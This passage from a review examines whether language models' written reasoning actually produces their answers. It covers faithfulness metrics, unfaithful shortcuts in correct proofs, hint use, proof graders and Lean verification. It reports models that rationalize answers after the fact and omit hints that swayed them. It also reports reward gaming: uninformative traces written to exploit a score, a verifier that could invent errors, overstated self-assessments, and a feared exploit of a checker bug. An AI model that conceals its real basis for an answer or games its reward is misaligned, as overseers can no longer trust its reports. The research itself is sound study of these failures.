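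*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the step bonuses for wrong solutions so that they average zero within each group. A better wrong attempt can still rank above a worse one, but sounding fluent does not raise the average bonus for wrong solutions.

Flawed reasoning is much less likely to pass a proof checker such as Lean, but someone first has to translate the problem into a form Lean can check. In the VeriLogic experiments, only 58.0% of the translations passed Lean's checks at first. Repeated repairs raised this to 99.6%, while the share of successful proofs reached 76.4%.

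## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the model used it to reach its answer. The proof may be a post-hoc rationalization, which can look exactly like real reasoning, so researchers have to test for it indirectly. They cut the written reasoning short to see whether the answer changes, or plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They also look for steps too weak to have led the model to its answer.

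### Two measures of a trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version of the first test. The researchers cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. If the model gives the same answer with no trace, it probably didn't need the trace to reach it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned this test into a score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Suppose a trace has T tokens. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its original answer after seeing the question and only the first k tokens, so that p_T is the probability with the full trace. Then:

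CIR = [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)] / T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, the original answer or any other, so:

JS(p, r) = h((p + r)/2) − (h(p) + h(r))/2, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With these logarithms, JS is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. Here are three invented traces, each cut at only four points to keep the arithmetic short:

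| Trace | Probability of the answer at each cut | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| The answer emerges gradually | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.30 |
| The answer is clear from the start | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.004 |
| The answer emerges early, then the model checks it | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.13 |

The model in the third row depends on its trace as much as the model in the first row does, but its score is less than half as high because most of its trace is checking.

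The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. A program deletes the final answer from the trace t, leaving t′. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the remaining steps to an answer ŷ, once with the question q and once without it:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

Suppose the question is 17 × 6 − 4. A reader can get 98 from the trace "17 × 6 = 102, then subtract 4" without seeing the question, so SR is 1. The trace "multiply first, then subtract" leaves out the numbers, so the reader needs the question to get 98, and SR is 0.

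Neither measure checks whether the steps are valid. The trace that multiplied a false area of 256 by 1/8 to get a volume of 32 would probably have an SR of 1, because that multiplication is easy to follow.

### Forty tasks before and after outcome training

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can mark. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the trace short on those tasks made almost no difference to the answer.

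Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Tasks that started with low scores tended to end with low scores.

Some traces lost nearly all their content. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, a Llama model trained in the same way ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions. On a task of rearranging a grid of numbers, the Qwen model became more accurate while its traces shrank to a list of operations without the intermediate grids.

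The team then trained more copies of the model to answer without writing a trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these copies were on average about 5 points more accurate than the models that wrote traces, but on the other tasks they were 18 points less accurate. The low scores therefore mostly come from tasks that the model can learn without writing a trace. An outcome reward provides little incentive to improve the reasoning on such tasks, because better reasoning would not produce more correct answers.

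Results were better on the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues describe the later traces as clearer and more detailed, but the one they print reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). The first two corners lie outside the region, but the triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area is also 4.5. CIR and SR can apparently both rise while a model is still rewarded for invalid arguments.

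### Two ways to raise the scores

As a first remedy, Yu and colleagues tried supervised training before GRPO. They chose eight tasks with scores near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions. They trained the small model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, then ran GRPO as before.

Without these examples, CIR ended at about 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. With 512, CIR was similar and SR reached about 0.75. Accuracy rose to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. Even two or eight examples raised CIR and SR noticeably, which suggests that the model could use written steps on these tasks but rarely learned to do so from outcome rewards alone.

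The second remedy needs no expert solutions. It adds one of the measures to the outcome reward:

R = outcome reward + β × CIR, or R = outcome reward + α × SR

Rewarding either measure generally raised the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, but a stricter version of the score that removes paraphrases of the question also rose.

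The traces gained more concrete steps and calculations, though some were wrong. In one printed sample, the model had to count the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527, which has 17. It wrote out an incorrect binary number with eight ones, then reported that the number had 16.

In *CRoS*, a different team (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious problem when they added the CIR reward to the training of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Its traces averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the outcome reward alone. On five kinds of puzzle that were not in the training data, it solved 34.2% of the puzzles, compared with 41.8% under the outcome reward alone and 37.0% before training.

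*CRoS* argues that cutting a trace cannot separate how much the model relies on the trace from how much information the cut removes. A model can exploit this by writing uninformative traces and partly guessing its answer, which makes the answer likely to change wherever the trace is cut. On the puzzle types used in training, accuracy was only slightly lower with the CIR reward than without it (32.5% against 34.5%). That may explain why the first paper, which tested models on the tasks they had trained on, found no loss of accuracy.

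The alternative in *CRoS* is to shuffle the lines of the trace instead of deleting any. The score is the drop in the log-probability of the answer:

F = ℓ(original trace) − average ℓ(shuffled traces)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the answer's tokens. Adding this score to the outcome reward raised accuracy on the unseen puzzles to 46.8%. CoT-Pass@K, averaged over several values of K, rose from 41.4% to 43.4%, so the benefit to soundness was small.

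Shuffling can also give misleading results for a proof that treats several independent cases. The proof can survive a change of order even though every case is essential, so it might score poorly for a reason unrelated to rationalization.

### Illogical steps in correct Putnam solutions

An illogical step in a correct solution can be a sign that the answer came from somewhere else. The main search for such steps by Arcuschin and colleagues covered 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess. An LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, examined the steps that led to each correct answer. It flagged a step if the deduction was obviously invalid, made the answer easier to reach, and was never corrected or acknowledged as a mistake. The researchers then reviewed every flagged solution by hand:

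| Model | Correct solutions | With a confirmed shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 (18.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 114 | 5 (4.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81 | 3 (3.7%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 172 | 2 (1.2%) |

The second and fourth rows show reasoning models, which the paper equates with models trained by RLVR. They had lower rates and solved more problems than their counterparts. This fits the evidence that outcome training can make reasoning sounder, though the models in each pair may differ in other ways.

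The rates are lower bounds. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 22.8% of the correct solutions from Claude's thinking mode and 9.9% of those from DeepSeek-R1. The paper does not describe a manual review of these new cases. Reasoning models still had lower rates than their counterparts.

The researchers call these steps unfaithful because a model that can recognize an error but relies on it without comment probably has some other basis for its answer. To test whether the models could recognize their errors, the researchers had them grade their own solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an illogical step in all 13 of its solutions with confirmed shortcuts. But it also reported an illogical step in 40 of its other 56 correct solutions, so this is weak evidence that it could recognize which steps were bad.

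Some invalid steps may have produced the answer. One problem from 2015 is to add up 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all whole-number side lengths a, b and c that form a triangle. Claude used 2 + 4 + 8 + … = −2 and gave the correct total, 17/21. The step is invalid as written because that sum grows without limit. However, the same algebra gives the right total if the sums are treated as formulas in a variable, with 2 substituted only at the end, so Claude could have reached the answer through the calculation it wrote.

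A problem from 1963 is to find the whole number a such that x² − x + a divides x¹³ + x + 90. Qwen 72B correctly answered 2 and wrote that "testing and verifying" had shown this. Its trace contains no test, so the written steps can't have produced the answer.

The team also had Claude make two new attempts at each of the 13 problems. Of the 26 attempts, 17 contained a shortcut, and only 5 of those reached the correct answer. Of the 9 without a shortcut, 8 were correct. On these problems, an outcome reward would therefore reward attempts without shortcuts more often, though it would still reward the five shortcut attempts that happened to be correct.

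### Influences the trace leaves out

A trace can also mislead by leaving out something that influenced the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" 198 times out of 200, in one case giving the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they reversed the question, making "yes" the correct answer, the model still answered "no" 126 times out of 200. In one of these traces, it argued that "south" has no practical meaning for places so far apart.

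The researchers tested 4,834 such pairs and counted a pair as unfaithful only if the contradiction was frequent and matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no". The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. In each unfaithful pair, the model usually answers one question wrongly and the other correctly, but the correct answer may result as much from the bias as from the written argument.

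Researchers can test more directly whether the written reasoning produced the answer by asking a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Reasoning models also described the influence of hints more often than the other non-reasoning models in the study.

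Whether a model acknowledges a hint may depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern is general, models are least likely to acknowledge a hint when it leads them to the correct answer.

The *CRoS* experiments isolate the effect of outcome rewards by testing the same model before and after training. A comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and another model cannot do this, because DeepSeek-R1 went through several kinds of training. When a hint changed Gemma's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 20.2% of the time before training with an outcome reward and 18.8% of the time after. The rate fell for three of the four types of hint and rose for the other. Outcome training therefore had little overall effect on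 how often this small model acknowledged the hints it used.

With the shuffling reward, the rate rose to 34.0%. But the same model also followed hints more often (its sycophancy rate was 21.8%, compared with 13.9% under the outcome reward) and declined unanswerable questions less often. The team suggests that a model that relies more on its trace is also more easily influenced by whatever the trace contains.

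### Withholding reward once the answer is settled

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, try to discourage models from continuing to reason after they have reached an answer. They stop a trace after each step and instruct the model to answer immediately. They call the first point at which the model answers correctly the "commitment point" and every later step "performative". If a ten-step trace first yields the correct answer after step 4, steps 5 to 10 are performative.

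Stopping every trace this way during training would be slow, so a trained probe identifies performative steps from a model's internal activity instead. During GRPO, a frozen copy of the original model processes each new rollout, and the probe scores the copy's activity, so the model under training cannot lower its score by changing how its own network represents the text. If the average score is too high, the rollout gets no reward and no advantage, even if its answer is correct.

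This table compares ordinary GRPO with the filtered version. For the tool-use task, the first two columns give the average share of flagged planning blocks within a solution. For the others, they give the share of solutions that the probe flagged:

| Task | Flagged, ordinary GRPO | Flagged, with filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0% | 77.8% → 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% |
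| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux (subject knowledge) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% |

The paper reports reductions of 11% to 100%, but the 100% on GSM8K represents about three solutions out of 500. Only the programming result is both large and clear. A GPT-4.1 judge that did not see the probe's scores supports that result, rating 73% of the filtered model's programming solutions as faithful, up from 49%. A length penalty shortened the traces but raised the flagged share to 37.4%.

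According to the paper's summary, accuracy was preserved or improved. For programming, that claim is based on the best score during training, which rose from 30% to 37%. The final models solved about 28 of the 131 test problems without the filter and 24 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The definition of commitment has weaknesses too. On a question with four options, a model that has barely started reasoning can pick the correct one by luck, and every later step then counts as performative. Checking an answer also counts as performative, even though a careful solver would do it. A trace that never yields the correct answer has no commitment point, so failed attempts can't contain performative steps. Among the ordinary model's solutions to the programming task, the top third by probe score were correct about 33% of the time, compared with 9% for the bottom third, so a high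 score is partly a sign that the problem was manageable for the model.

Parekh and Goyal distinguish this property from others. On their measure, a short invalid proof could score better than a valid proof followed by a long restatement. The filter might save time and make traces easier to read, but the experiment doesn't show that it reduces false positives.

### What an early answer can show

A model may settle on its answer early simply because the task is easy. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how well DeepSeek-R1's final answer could be predicted from its internal activity and from its written trace. On MMLU-Redux, where many questions mainly require recall, a probe of the internal activity could often identify the final answer almost immediately, long before a reader could tell it from the text. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence in the answer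 was at least 90% from beginning to end.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader both started near chance and improved at almost the same rate, so the model was apparently working out its answer as it wrote. The same model can therefore rationalize on one question and reason on the next, and a single rate for the model would not show this difference. Results also varied with model size. On the same MMLU questions, the final answer was readable earlier in the largest DeepSeek model than in a version with 1.5 billion parameters, which had to work out more of the answer in its trace.

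Truncation also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, because it has learned to finish its reasoning before answering and the test interrupts it with an instruction it would never have written itself. Boppana and colleagues suggest this as a reason their smaller models' forced answers were less accurate than the probe's predictions. If the interruption itself lowers accuracy, the trace will look more necessary than it was, so a high CIR is weaker evidence than a low one.

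The main alternative to truncating a trace is editing it, for example by inserting a mistake, but an edited trace can be just as unnatural. *LIFT* (2025) defends truncation by arguing that an edited step may conflict with later steps, whereas a truncated trace is at least consistent.

Even when the score is low, the model may have used its trace. Giving the same answer without the trace shows only that the trace was unnecessary. A network can have two routes to an answer, just as a person can both remember that 12 × 12 is 144 and work it out. The test in which Mang and colleagues made a model answer immediately has the same limitation. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) found a mixture of routes in models that rate image quality. Swapping in traces written for other images showed that outcome training had made the traces more useful, but had also improved how the model used the image and trace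 together to produce a rating.

A reasoning trace can be a sound argument even if it played no part in producing the answer, and it may also describe the model's process accurately. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* notes that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, for example if the model had already done the same calculation internally.

<!-- Note to the editor: Chen et al. (Anthropic, 2025) is left out. The source tool marked the paper "not to be used", and the Anthropic post supplied here reports the same study. -->

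## Tasks in which the argument itself is marked

Guessing isn't enough to pass a problem that asks for a proof, because the argument itself is marked. In 2025, two teams took problems with short answers and marked both the answer and the argument in each solution, which showed how many correct answers lacked a valid argument.

### Inequalities marked by answer and by step

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) turns olympiad-style inequalities into questions with short answers. Its benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 test problems written by IMO-level medallists. About half require finding the best possible constant in an inequality, and the rest require choosing the sign, such as ≤ or >, that belongs between two expressions.

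One of their training problems shows how much easier the answer can be than the proof. The task is to find the largest C for which

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

holds for all real a, b and c. A model that tries only a = b = c = ½ gets 3√2/2, which is correct. A proof also has to show that no other values give a smaller total. By Minkowski's inequality, the left side is at least √(x² + (3 − x)²), where x = a + b + c. Since x² + (3 − x)² = 2(x − 3/2)² + 9/2, the total can never fall below √(9/2), which is 3√2/2.

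One LLM judge checked each final answer. Four others each looked for a single flaw: generalizing from examples, logical gaps, unjustified rounding or wrong calculations. A solution counted as fully correct only if it passed all five judges, so the two scores give a false positive rate:

| Model | Correct answer | Passed all five judges | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
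| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5% | 5.0% | 90% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% | 14% |

Gemini's rate represents only 2 of 14 correct answers. The models could write at most 10,000 tokens, which probably explains the low answer scores of Gemini and o3, since both did better with a higher limit. However, o1's overall score stayed at 8.0% even with 40,000 tokens.

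The judges made some mistakes. On solutions labelled by people, three of the step judges agreed with the label at least 91% of the time, but the calculation judge agreed only 71% of the time. If each step judge wrongly flagged 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, about 19% of sound solutions would fail, far too few to explain a 92% failure rate.

The judges' strictness matters more. Among all the models' solutions, including those with wrong answers, they found logical gaps in 85.0%, generalization from examples in 59.7%, and calculation errors in only 6.8%. Most of the failures were therefore missing justifications, and some of those gaps may have been easy to fill.

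### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used thirteen human judges to grade 5,062 proofs by six models. Each judge had competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of selection for it. The grading guidelines defined which omissions were acceptable, to prevent overly strict marking. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so each judge's error rate is about 5%.

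For 112 problems with a final answer, the team kept only solutions that reached the correct answer and then marked their proofs. Of o3's correct answers, 59.5% had a valid proof, a false positive rate of 40.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar answer score but lost only about 8% of its answer accuracy when a valid proof was also required. The team had models try again after a wrong answer, so some of the correct answers took several attempts and are more likely to be lucky.

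The two studies give conflicting results for o3 and o4-mini. On IneqMath, o4-mini's false positive rate was much higher than o3's, but in the Open Proof Corpus o3 did notably worse than both o4-mini and Gemini. Different problems and marking rules may explain the conflict.

Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the corpus, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3.

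### Why a low proof score is not a false positive rate

Both studies marked the argument behind each correct answer. Many other comparisons set a high answer score on one test beside a low proof score on another. For example, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 but only 6% on one of their proof-writing tasks. The proof task used different problems, which o4-mini may simply have been unable to solve, so the low score doesn't mean that 94% of its AIME answers had flawed reasoning.

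Even on the same problems, some solutions that fail as proofs are not false positives, because their final answers are also wrong. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, answers 80 correctly and gives a valid proof for 50 of those. Of the 50 solutions that fail as proofs, 20 have the wrong answer and 30 are false positives. The false positive rate is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Mahdavi and colleagues reported that 3.8% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions were fully correct, and the rest likewise include some with wrong answers.

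Partial credit also makes average marks hard to interpret. An average of 50% could mean that half the proofs were perfect and half worthless, or that every proof was half finished. The prompt can affect the results too, because a model asked for a rigorous proof may reason more carefully than one asked only for a final answer.

### Proof scores in 2026

The models in both 2025 studies are now well behind the best. At the 2025 IMO, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get full marks, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. *Наздогнав людей* (2026), from the news site InternetUA, adds that Huawei also announced a perfect score and that RedNote submitted its solutions to the IMO's organizers for marking. Only seven of the 666 human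 contestants got full marks.

Models still had difficulty with more advanced proofs in mid-2026. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 245 proof problems from sources such as university courses and doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. A proof passed only if a trained verifier accepted it on all eight readings, so some valid proofs may have failed. In June, the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems right, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

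Newer models do much better on research mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that has retired its competition problems because they became too easy for models. Its current tests draw on recent research papers. Models give final answers in one test and write formal proofs in another. In a third, BrokenArXiv, they are asked to prove false claims. The best overall score rose in a year from just under 20% (GPT-5) to 80.6% (GPT-6.1 Sol).

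On the August 2026 tests, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, and it presented all its wrong final answers as guesses. That is a large change from the models in the Open Proof Corpus. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, still sometimes claimed to have proved something false. These results show how honest models are when they fail, but not how often their correct answers have flawed arguments.

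### Training on whole proofs

To reward proofs without an answer key, Shao and colleagues trained a language model as a verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2. The verifier reads a proof, lists any problems and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its marking guidelines are the same for every proof, whereas Mang and colleagues used rubrics specific to each problem.

The verifier learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored. If the expert score is s and the verifier's score is s′, its reward was at first

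1 − |s′ − s|

provided that it used the required format. This is itself an outcome reward, with the verdict as the answer. Faced with a flawed proof, the verifier could invent an error that wasn't there, give the right score and collect the full reward.

To prevent this, the team trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so the gain partly measures how well the verifier learned to get high ratings from it.

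The proof generator had a similar weakness. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. The team therefore rewarded the proof and the self-assessment together:

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the rating of its self-assessment. If m is 1, the rewards are:

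| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't find a valid proof therefore does better to admit it.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The verifier analyzed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received full marks. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely.

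Experts marked the finished system's competition proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and revised them for up to 16 rounds, so a single attempt would be less reliable. The results show that rewarding whole proofs can work, but how much the reward contributed is unclear because the comparison models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differ from the system in many other ways.

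### How reliable automated graders are

Training of this kind depends on an accurate verifier. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of valid proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models were also more likely to change their verdict when they graded the same proof again.

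Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. One prompt that required a strict step-by-step check reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because the model began to reject valid proofs.

Naik and colleagues found that graders commonly miss errors in two ways. A grader may repeat the faulty step in its own analysis and approve it, or it may fill in a missing argument itself and then treat the proof as complete. One of their prompts makes use of the second tendency by asking the grader to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

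The strictest prompt alone led GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to the correct error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs, while at least one of a set of 12 prompts did so in 137. But these prompts also caused many valid proofs to be rejected. The team's final method therefore collects 12 verdicts from a revised set of prompts and accepts a proof if at least 8 are favourable. On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

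Kong and colleagues also compared the grading models' explanations with expert analyses of 888 proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it both rejected the proof and gave an explanation that agreed with the experts for only 55.1%. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had wrong or incomplete reasons.

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. If half the proofs in a batch were valid, about 39% of those it accepted would be flawed. That share would probably be lower for ordinary proofs, because the team selected proofs that were hard to judge.

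Models have particular trouble judging their own proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the proofs written by three other models. This is a concern for systems like DeepSeekMath-V2, whose generator starts each round as a copy of the verifier, so the two may miss the same errors.

### Proofs in a minimal language

A program can replace the LLM judge if the model writes its proof in a formal language. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write, check or complete such proofs. Many tasks use a logic language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. The problems consist of abstract symbols, so memorized mathematics helps little. A checker ignores small departures from the required format and finds the first real error.

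Models with similar scores on tests that mark only the final answer can score very differently on tasks that mark the argument. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 87% and 92% on MATH-500, but on one proof-writing task they scored 35%, 49% and 94%.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write an invalid step in a proof but reject the same step when shown it on its own. Arcuschin and colleagues had taken a model's ability to recognize its own errors as a sign that its answer had some other basis. In ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, however, the model is given the conclusion and only has to prove it. Some recognizable errors may therefore be lapses in carrying out a plan, rather than attempts to justify an answer the model reached some other way.

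### Lean and the Riemann hypothesis

Lean extends this kind of checking to research mathematics. In training, the reward for a Lean proof can still be 1 or 0:

R = 1 if Lean accepts the proof of the required statement, and 0 otherwise.

A reward for a valid proof has the same form as an outcome reward, but a single invalid step makes the whole proof fail. A model that finds f(x) = kx by trying a few simple functions would earn nothing until it had also ruled out every other function. The reward still doesn't cover the trace the model writes before the proof, which could be full of mistakes without making an accepted proof any less valid.

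Until recently, formal proofs took too much labour for most research. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that it took about 20 years of human work to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. Progress on benchmarks has also been fast. In March, the best model in *FormalProofBench* (2026) proved only 33.5% of 200 graduate-level problems.

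On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it takes up about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. The communities confirmed four things:

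- **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before the proof appeared.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem Alpöge proved.
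- **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, accepted it. So did several independent checkers in different programming languages.

Others looked for hidden assumptions. Rubinstein (2026) found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the copy of Mathlib used in the proof was identical to the official one, so no one had altered a definition.

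A bug in the checker could still let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found a burst of such bugs in 2026 as AI models became good at searching for them. Some worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked. Breitner's response was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche also accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof.

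Together, these checks establish that the theorem is true without anyone having to read 17 million lines.

### What a formal check leaves open

A formal statement may not mean what its author intended, as with VeriLogic's translated questions. The mathematics blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

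That mistake makes the statement false, so no one could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous in training. If a faulty translation required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the conditions, so the statement would be trivially true. A model could then earn the full reward without doing the intended mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already had the necessary definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and an error in any definition could change the statement's meaning. The formal theorem may also be weaker than the one the paper claims. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main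 theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Readers still have to separately check any explanation in ordinary language. With help from several AI models, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann hypothesis proof for human readers. The November 22 draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The theorem is not in doubt, but a reader could not yet verify it from the guide alone.

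Many subjects have no formal language for their most important steps. Lean could check a physicist's algebra, but not whether the equations describe a violin with a mute on its bridge. It also couldn't check whether two photographs show the same skin disease. For steps like these, a person or another language model still has to judge the argument.
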